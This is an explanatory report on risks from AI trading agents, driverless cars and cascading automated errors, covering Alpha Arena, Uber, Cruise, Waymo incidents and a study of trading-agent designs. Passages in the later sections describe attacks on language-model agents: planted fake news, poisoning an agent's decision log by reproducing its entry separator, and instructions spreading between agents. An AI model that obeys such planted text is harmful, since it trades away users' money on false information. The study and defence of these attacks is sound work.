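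Regulators have so far mostly given brokers questions to consider rather than rules. *GenAI*, part of the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, warns that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended. Their reasoning may be hard to trace, they may expose sensitive data, and a badly chosen goal could lead them to harm investors. General-purpose models may also lack the necessary knowledge of finance. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to involve people, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* includes agents that execute trades among the types that firms are starting to explore, and adds that its observations create no new requirements. All of this advice is for firms, and a customer who connects her own agent has no compliance department to follow it.

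### How one account goes wrong

An agent can lose a customer's money by following an instruction too literally. A customer who tells an agent to buy $100 of a stock every time its price drops 2% in a day probably wants at most one purchase a day. But suppose the stock stays down 2% from 10 a.m. until the market closes at 4 p.m. An agent that checks every minute, the highest frequency that Robinhood's employee-test terms mention, could buy 360 times and spend $36,000, or everything in the account if it holds less. A daily limit would prevent this, but a limit of $100 per order wouldn't, because every order is for $100.

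Agents can also get quantities wrong. If a customer wants $200 of a $12 stock and the agent orders 200 shares, it spends $2,400. A limit on each order does help here, and Roberts reports that Robinhood lets customers set one. Errors can be larger with cryptocurrency because software usually stores an amount as a whole number of very small units. An agent that assumes nine decimal places for a token that has six will send 1,000 times too much, and a transfer on a blockchain generally can't be reversed.

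An agent may also act sensibly on false or outdated information. Someone who owns a little-traded stock could publish a fake takeover announcement, wait for agents to buy, and sell to them at the higher price. Robinhood suggests that customers ask their agents to consider news and "social sentiment", and it plans to sell access to a service that looks for stocks people are talking about online. Such a service could be useful, but it also gives fraudsters a reason to promote stocks online. An agent should at least look for the announcement on the company's own website before it buys. Old prices can do similar damage. Friday's price may look normal on Monday, so the software should reject any price without a recent timestamp.

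An agent can lose money just by trading too often. Suppose buying and later selling a stock costs 0.1% in total, mainly because buyers pay slightly more than sellers get. An agent that buys and sells with the whole account once a week loses about 5% a year to these costs. If it does so twice every trading day, it loses about 40%, even if its choices are no worse than average. The agent itself also costs money. Several of the data services that Robinhood offers cost $10 a month each after a free trial, so subscribing to one would take 6% a year from a $2,000 account. Robinhood also plans to charge for most of the models by how much text they process, so an agent that checks the market every minute would cost more than one that checks once a day.

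Checking for a profit is a poor way to detect these errors. If the agent buys 200 shares instead of $200 worth and the price goes up, the mistake makes money and the customer may never look into it. She should compare the agent's orders with her instructions, whatever the account is worth, and add up the costs separately.

### Trials with real money

Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1, is the best-known public test of whether language models can trade profitably. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six models each got $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

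| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The agents' combined funds fell from $60,000 to about $42,300. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a slightly higher loss for OpenAI's model, at 63%.

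The models received only numerical data, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, so the season didn't test whether false news could fool them. Nof1 also found that small changes to the prompt could change how they traded. The results therefore apply to each model only with the prompt it was given, and a customer who writes her own instructions might get quite different results.

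A shorter follow-up, called season 1.5, ended in early December 2025 after two weeks. A version of Grok won, gaining 12% on average across four competitions and making money in all of them, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025). GPT-5.1 came second, although GPT-5 had come last in the first season. The newer models may have been better, or the ranking may have been mostly luck.

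Two weeks is far too short to tell. Let *S* be a trader's average yearly return above what cash would earn, divided by the typical size of the yearly ups and downs (their standard deviation). This is called the Sharpe ratio. Over *T* years, skill adds to the total return in proportion to *T*, but if the ups and downs are independent, luck grows only in proportion to √*T*. Skill therefore stands out from luck by *S* × √*T*. Researchers usually want this to be about 2 before they rule out luck, which requires

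**T = (2 ÷ S)²**

A very good trader with an *S* of 1 would need four years to prove their skill, and one with an *S* of 2 would need a year. Two weeks would be enough only if *S* were about 10, far above what successful funds normally sustain.

Comparing several models makes it even easier to mistake luck for skill, because one will come first even if none has any skill. If a model with no skill has an even chance of making money in each of four independent competitions, it has a 1 in 16 chance of making money in all four. Among six such models, the chance that at least one does so is 32%. Season 1.5's competitions weren't independent because they took place in the same two weeks, so one lucky bet on the direction of the market could have made money in all four.

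Other public trials haven't settled the question. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that most such contests lose money and run only briefly, and quotes the blogger Jim Moran's view that most are too short and noisy for firm conclusions. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, by magis, calls the public results so far "indistinguishable from random". As its title suggests, there is a gap in the evidence, since a firm whose agent made money would have good reason to keep quiet. In May 2026, Nof1 was still preparing its second season, in which the models will be able to search the web, think for longer and take several steps before a trade. Its founder, Jay Azhang, whose company sells tools for building trading agents, told ThinkAdvisor that simply giving a language model money and letting it trade is "not a thing yet".

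A short trial can still show how much risk an agent takes, because the size of its daily gains and losses becomes clear much sooner than their average. A customer can watch those swings for two weeks with a small deposit, or with no real money, before deciding how much she can afford to lose. GPT-5's account fell so far that it would have had to gain 142% to get back to $10,000.

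## Vehicles that drive without a person at the wheel

The software in a driverless car does the driving because a person would have no time to approve each turn of the wheel. People in a remote office help when the software is uncertain, usually by answering its queries rather than steering.

### What the remote staff do

Waymo classes its cars as Level 4 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. At Level 4, the software handles all the driving within set areas or conditions, and must stop the car safely by itself if something fails. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, defines remote assistance in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) as information or advice that a person in another place gives to such a car.

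Suppose a Waymo reaches a junction where the traffic lights have lost power.

1. The software recognises the dark lights and treats the junction as a four-way stop.
2. If it is unsure whether to go, it sends a question to Waymo's "fleet response" team, as Insurance Journal (2025) calls the remote staff.
3. The car waits. In a filing with a California regulator, Waymo says that its cars stay put until someone answers, which usually happens promptly.
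4. Someone answers, and the car drives on or stays where it is.

Remote assistance works like an approval gate, except that the software decides when an action needs approval. If it makes a mistake with high confidence, it sends no request, so the remote staff don't review the action.

### California's permits

California requires companies to test autonomous vehicles in two phases before they can apply to offer a commercial service. In the first phase, an employee called a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. In the second, nobody is at the wheel. Rules adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that their hardware, software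 and operations are safe.

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues these permits, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) oversees passenger service. In August 2026, the CPUC ruled on Waymo's request for approval of an updated passenger safety plan, which Waymo needed because it was expanding its territory and adding a new type of vehicle (CPUC, 2026).

Meeting the mileage requirement is only weak evidence that a car is safe. If a car crashes at a rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is about e^(−*rn*). American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 61% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. The regulator therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case and on what it learns after the service starts.

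The 2026 rules give California's DMV more information about driverless cars and more ways to restrict them. Companies must report collisions, miles driven, failures of the driving system and cars that get stuck. Since 1 July, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV's best-known sanction used to be suspending a permit altogether. It can now also limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars operate, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains.

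### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, according to NTSB preliminary findings reported by KQED. The car covered more than 300 feet in that time, so an alert driver could probably have stopped. But Herzberg wasn't at a crosswalk, and Uber hadn't programmed the software to recognise and react to jaywalkers, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions,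 so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path.

The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. To prevent erratic stops, Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the software was in control, and relied on the safety driver instead. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and the software's audible warning came about 0.2 seconds before it. The NTSB found that she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

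The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its safety drivers badly and doing little about complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that is usually right. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and seldom reviewed video from the driver-facing camera. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

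Uber had in effect removed a working brake because a person was there to do the same job, but it didn't check that she was doing it. A shop would make the same mistake if it dropped its refund cap because a clerk now approves refunds.

### What Cruise's car did after the crash

The car in the second case had no safety driver. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet and injured her severely (Fortune, 2024).

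Pulling over is usually the right response to a minor collision because it clears the road. Here it was very dangerous, and the software chose it because it had misread what had just happened. Recovery procedures in general have this weakness, because they start when something has gone wrong, which is also when the software is most likely to misread the situation. A trading agent that repeats an order because the confirmation got lost makes the same kind of mistake.

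Cruise might have survived the crash, but its reporting made matters much worse. The next morning, its employees described the accident to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. According to the Justice Department, they tried to show a video, but technical trouble kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, though the report had to cover what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it didn't correct the omission then or in a further report ten days after the accident.

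The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Luu's summary of the later investigation, the DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video, which Cruise disputed. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors. Cruise says the firm's evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in the briefings of 3 October. According to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024), the firm did find that staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself" and that the company gave journalists an incomplete video because it was fixated on blaming the human driver.

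Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that the law firm Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors and that the firm's report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. The Justice Department's case didn't depend on that report. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 in exchange for a deferred prosecution. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

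Cruise's reports covered events only up to when the car first stopped. The lesson for anyone deploying an agent is to record what it did after its first error as well as the error itself.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove past them while children could still be crossing.

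Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars could move when they should have waited for a school bus. Its software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the rule against blocking the bus would override the rule to wait for it.

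All 3,067 driverless cars had the fault because they ran the same software. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September and recorded the first known incident on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, so the last cars got it eight weeks after the first known incident. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions. Waymo declared a recall in December, but this was a formality because every car already had the new software.

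Updating 3,067 cars in two weeks looks like an advantage of software over people, since nobody could retrain that many human drivers as quickly, but the fix was less complete than it seemed. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB notes that several human drivers also passed the bus.

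In that case the software stopped and asked the right question, but a person's wrong answer overrode the stop. Waymo could guard against this by requiring a second opinion whenever an answer contradicts the camera images. A shop could do the same when a clerk approves a refund that the delivery record seems to rule out.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the period includes the summer holidays and someone has to notice a violation before it can be cited.

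### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could handle dark traffic lights, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But some cars requested confirmation before crossing. The first lights failed around noon, and at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers came late, and cars waited in the road for them.

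The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog builds. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per question, so together they answer 40 a minute. On a normal day 10 questions a minute arrive, and the team looks overstaffed. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the newest has to wait 15 minutes. In general, the queue grows whenever

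**questions per minute × minutes per answer > number of assistants**

Real queues eventually stop growing because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then a large part of the fleet is stopped in traffic. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. A remote assistant who handles each car separately may therefore clear one to move while another is still blocking it.

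The power cut left all the cars needing help at once. If cars needed help independently of one another, a team with four times the capacity it normally needs would almost never fall behind. The average workload is therefore a bad guide to how many people a deployer needs, for much the same reason that the shop's average daily loss was no guide to its losses on a night of organised fraud.

Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of remote staff to cars, so it is unknown how thinly the team was staffed. In January, a Waymo representative had refused to give state officials the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

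Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask people for help less often. During a regional power cut, the company can now tell the whole fleet how to treat dark traffic lights, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as a product director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This is probably right for dark lights, which the cars already handled well. But it also removes a human check from every car at once, so a mistake in the instruction would spread across the city, as the school-bus fault did.

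### Freeways, and a fix that didn't hold

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It suspended this service in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

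On 11 November the California DMV barred driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways. It called the vehicles "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that service on ordinary streets continued. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

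This is a better sanction than Cruise's all-or-nothing suspension because it withdraws only Waymo's permission to do what its cars did badly. But the regulator imposed it only after two rounds of incidents. As with the school buses, Waymo identified a fault, installed a fix and resumed normal service before anyone outside the company had established that the fix worked.

### Tesla and the federal rules

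Most states require much less than California. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards, but the federal government doesn't approve cars before they go on the road.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seater without the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors that federal standards assume a car has. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards didn't apply. Tesla's robotaxi network also includes Model Y cars, some with human safety monitors. The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026) reports that in October the company said it hoped to start selling Cybercabs to the public by the end of the year.

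NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings to rewrite the standards, on subjects such as brake pedals, windshield wipers and mirrors, and the old standards apply until it finishes (Abraham, 2026, *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*). These changes concern a car's required equipment, so they wouldn't have prevented any of the failures described above, which all involved software, supervision or staffing.

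By mid-November Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese report on NHTSA's data, says four involved driverless cars moving under 5 mph and caused no injuries. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, one of them travelling at 53 mph. Tesla withheld the descriptions of those four as confidential. Without knowing how many miles the cars drove, we can tell little from these crashes about whether the Cybercab is safer than a human driver.

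### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo has published far more. Potter reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, set out their method in a 2025 journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

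They calculated

**reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per million miles ÷ human crashes per million miles)**

Waymo's crashes are fairly easy to count because the company has to report them to NHTSA. The crash rate for human drivers is harder to measure, and researchers calculated it from police records and traffic estimates for the same cities. They included only ordinary streets and adjusted for the busier areas where Waymo's cars mostly drive. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report all of these crashes to the police.

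That last adjustment favours Waymo, but it can't explain the whole result. If police record 2.7 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, the true number is 4, and Waymo has 0.8, then the reduction is 80% with the adjustment and 70% without it.

A stronger objection is that Waymo's cars are newer and better equipped than the average car, so some of the safety benefit might come from the vehicle. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, tested this using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Swiss Re has its own reasons to price risk correctly, but Waymo also took part in this study.

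There is less independent evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell. The lower rate supports the claim that the cars are improving, but it doesn't show how they compare with human drivers.

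Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. In the formula given earlier for a clean record, e^(−*rn*) falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, and dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. In December 2025 Waymo said its fleet had driven more than 100 million miles, a distance in which human drivers would have had about one fatal accident.

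Waymo's cars therefore probably injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. The published comparisons don't establish this for freeways, and they don't cover Tesla. They also leave out harm that isn't a crash, such as the ambulance that waited 40 minutes and the incidents involving school buses.

Human crash rates include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a driverless car could beat the average and still do worse than a careful person. In January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child who had run out from between cars near a school in Santa Monica. She reported minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a model of human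 reactions, and it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a school.

### What a shop can copy

A shop's refund agent can fail in all the ways these cars did. The shop's most useful precaution may be to plan for a day when every case needs a person. If the agent normally escalates 5% of its 2,000 daily requests, one clerk can handle the 100 cases in five hours. If the parcel company's tracking system fails and the agent escalates 1,500, the same clerk needs more than nine working days. The shop should decide beforehand what the agent does when nobody answers an escalation.

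Stopping a refund agent is nearly always safe, because the worst result is usually an annoyed customer whose refund arrives a few days late. A car that stops in a junction may hold up an ambulance. A shop that can stop its agent at once therefore has an option that Waymo didn't have on the evening of the power cut.

The shop may also reasonably accept 40 wrong payments a day if preventing them would cost more than $2,400, since it bears the loss and can sometimes get the money back. A robotaxi company can't reason this way about a pedestrian, who didn't agree to the risk and whose injury can't be undone by a refund. This is why the company completes 50,000 miles of testing and a safety case before carrying its first passenger, and why it would be excessive to demand the same of an agent that can spend at most $60 at a time.

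Waymo's safety record shouldn't reassure the shop much, though. Waymo's software does one job in limited areas after years of testing, and a person can't get it to run a red light by claiming to be its supervisor. The shop needs to compare its own agent with people, which it can do far more cheaply than Waymo could. It can give the same 500 old requests to its agent and its clerks and count the errors each makes.

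## How one error spreads to other steps, agents and firms

A wrong refund costs the shop $60, but the error may not end there. The agent's explanation stays on the customer's file, where other software can read it and act on it. A cascade is a chain in which one error causes further errors in later steps, other agents or other firms. Errors spread by three routes:

- A wrong output becomes the evidence for a later step.
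- One agent's output becomes another agent's input.
- Many firms' agents react alike because they share a model or a source of news.

### Notes that outlive the case

Errors compound within one task, as the 20-step example showed, but an agent that keeps notes can also carry an error into the next task. In the earlier case, a misread delivery record led to a false note that a customer's parcel never arrived. When she reports another lost parcel in March, the agent finds the note, concludes that thieves are active on her street and pays without looking up the delivery, which is a reasonable decision given what is on file.

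Some published trading agents can carry an error from one run into later ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined TradingAgents, a research design with over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. TradingAgents adds text written by the model to a log of past decisions, and the model can reproduce the marker that separates entries. A planted news story could therefore lead the model to write an entry about a trade that never happened, with a lesson attached, and later runs would treat both as real experience.

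The shop can reduce this risk by attaching the delivery record to every note that relies on it, so that the next step can read the record instead of the agent's summary.

### One agent's output as another's input

Suppose the shop has a second agent that chooses delivery companies, partly by counting lost parcels in the refund notes. If one misreading caused all 40 wrong payments a day, the second agent would count 1,200 parcels as lost in a month. It might then drop a company that had delivered every one of them, and correcting the refund agent wouldn't restore the contract.

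The second agent has done nothing wrong here, so a search for faulty agents would clear it. Wang and Saxena call this propagation without compromise, and distinguish it from infection, in which planted text makes an agent follow an instruction and also repeat it to others. They estimate how far an infection would spread with a formula from the study of epidemics:

**R = k × p**

An outbreak can keep growing only if each infected agent infects more than one other agent on average. This average, *R*, equals *kp*, where *k* is the number of agents that read each message and *p* is the chance that a reader obeys the planted text and passes it on. In the cited tests of prompt injection, the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed planted instructions 10.7% of the time. At that rate, *R* is 1.07 with ten readers, and one infected agent has a 14% chance of starting an outbreak that never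 dies out. With 20 readers, the chance is 85%.

These figures are probably too high, because an agent that obeys an instruction doesn't always pass it on, and the formula assumes that each message reaches agents that haven't seen the text before. Still, the formula shows why a shared message board is risky. If the deployer doubles the number of agents reading the board, that cancels the benefit of halving *p* with a better model.

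### The $23 million book

Two simple pricing programs produced a cascade in 2011. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, described it in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. His lab wanted *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies on Amazon for about $1.7 million and $2.2 million.

Eisen watched the prices and worked out the two sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, one seller set its price to 0.9983 times its rival's, presumably to be the cheapest. A few hours later, the rival set its price to about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the rival didn't own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if anyone ordered, so it needed a markup.

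One round therefore multiplied both prices by

**0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268**

or an increase of about 27%. Starting from $50, the price after *n* rounds is $50 × 1.268ⁿ. It reaches about $540 after ten rounds and $5,800 after 20. After 55 rounds, or about eight weeks at one round a day, it passes $23 million. The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before somebody stepped in, and it dropped to about $106.

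Each rule looks harmless by itself, and a tester who ran either program against a rival with a fixed price would have seen its price settle immediately. When the two programs respond to each other, prices rise without limit if the product of their multipliers is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1. If the higher-priced seller had matched its rival's price instead, both prices would have dropped by 0.17% a round and halved after about 407 rounds. That downward loop is much slower, but it costs sellers more because plenty of people would buy a kettle for half its cost, whereas nobody buys a textbook for $23 million.

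A shop can catch both loops by comparing each price with what it charged for the same item a month earlier. Comparing it with the rival's price won't help, because the loop changes that price too.

### When agents react alike

The booksellers' programs responded to each other, but an error can also hit many companies at once without any contact between them. On 12 December 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a pricing program used by many British sellers on Amazon, cut the prices of their goods to a penny for about an hour. A seller could have reviewed its own pricing rules beforehand without finding the fault.

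A false news report can also cause many trading programs to make the same error at once. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. Many trading programs read the post, and American shares lost $136 billion in value within minutes before recovering.

Language models add a common way of reading the news. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 models on one set of questions, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In another study they cite, ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation *ρ*, the number of independent forecasters that *n* of them are worth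 is

**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

so ten forecasters worth 1.4 have a *ρ* of about 0.68.

A second agent that checks the first may make the same mistakes. Suppose a shop's first agent makes 40 wrong payments a day. If the checker misses 2% of wrong payments and its mistakes are independent of the first agent's, fewer than one a day gets through on average, but if it misreads half of the cases that the first agent misread, 20 get through. Buying the checker from another supplier may reduce this overlap less than the shop expects, so the shop should measure it by running both agents on the same past requests.

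### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell several percent within minutes and mostly recovered within the hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets.

1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
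2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They soon began selling them, often to one another.
3. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. Other buyers withdrew. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others but added only about 200 to their holdings.
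5. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms had paused their trading programs, and some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The fund's program treated high trading volume as a sign that there were many buyers. If two firms passed the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times in a minute, they would add 10,000 to the volume and the program would sell another 900, even if neither firm wanted to keep any contracts. Like the booksellers' programs, it treated another program's output as information about the market.

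People still dispute the cause. The futures exchange objected that the fund's order was only 1.3% of that day's volume in the contract. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which is called spoofing. The CFTC said that he had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. But *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) found it unlikely that his orders caused the crash, and put more weight on the fund's order and the state of the market. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017) found that the high-frequency traders hadn't changed their behaviour when prices fell.

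These accounts are compatible. A large order, a nervous market and traders following their usual rules may all have been necessary, and if so, no single firm could have found the danger by testing its own software. The five-second pause seems to have worked even though nobody knew the cause.

### Fifteen trading designs

Wang and Saxena ask whether language-model agents could do something similar. They rated 15 academic designs for trading agents using their FARSIGHT framework, which has four measures of how well a design copes with a market shock and five of how well it resists attack.

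Of the 60 ratings for coping with shocks, 39 were no credit and none were full credit. No paper described a way to stop trading without first waiting for the language model. Even in its fastest configuration, TradingAgents took more than four minutes to reach a decision, and the entire 2010 market slide lasted only a little longer. No paper combined a record of where news came from with a requirement for a second source.

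Seven of the 15 designs have public code, which Wang and Saxena audited with Claude Sonnet 5.5. None of the seven has code outside the model that enforces a stop-loss (a rule that sells a holding once it has lost a set amount) or a limit on holdings. Two run model-written code without isolating it from the rest of the computer. The paper on one design, QuantAgent, describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the design's public code contains neither.

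These gaps matter less than they first seem to, because all seven releases are research prototypes that can't place an order. If someone connected one to an American broker, its orders would also go through the broker's compulsory checks. But people copy popular public code, and someone who copied QuantAgent after reading the paper would wrongly think she had a stop-loss. The ratings measure what the papers mention, and the audit isn't fully independent, since Claude had the authors' ratings of the papers while it worked.

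### One headline, three models

Wang and Saxena then tested three models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, as traders. They told each model that it held 300 shares of a company, how the price had moved in the last five minutes and whether the holding was losing money. In half the cases, they also included an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model could buy, sell or hold.

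Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the headline, and the other two models sold in all of them. When they sold, it was all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded; DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if its holding was already losing money; and Gemini often bought after a fall, though it sometimes sold if it had a loss.

The models also received four real hoaxes. All three always sold in response to a fake press release that, in 2000, cut the market value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. DeepSeek and Gemini also nearly always sold in response to the false White House tweet and a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna almost always held in those two cases and usually replied that the news needed confirmation.

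A deployer who tests an agent only on famous hoaxes may be testing its memory of them. Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the tweet said "the President", but in only 28% when it had the original name, Barack Obama. In most of its other replies to the original, Gemini recognised the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax.

### The simulated market

Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading by many such agents in one stock with a true value of $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, with the same probabilities of buying and selling as one of the three models. The simulation also included ordinary investors, called value traders, who bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above.

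The market then received one of three shocks: the fake headline, a gradual sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes. The third shock by itself caused a fall about as large as the one in 2010. The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek.

| Situation | Fake headline | Gradual sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
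| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| With the pause used by US exchanges | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
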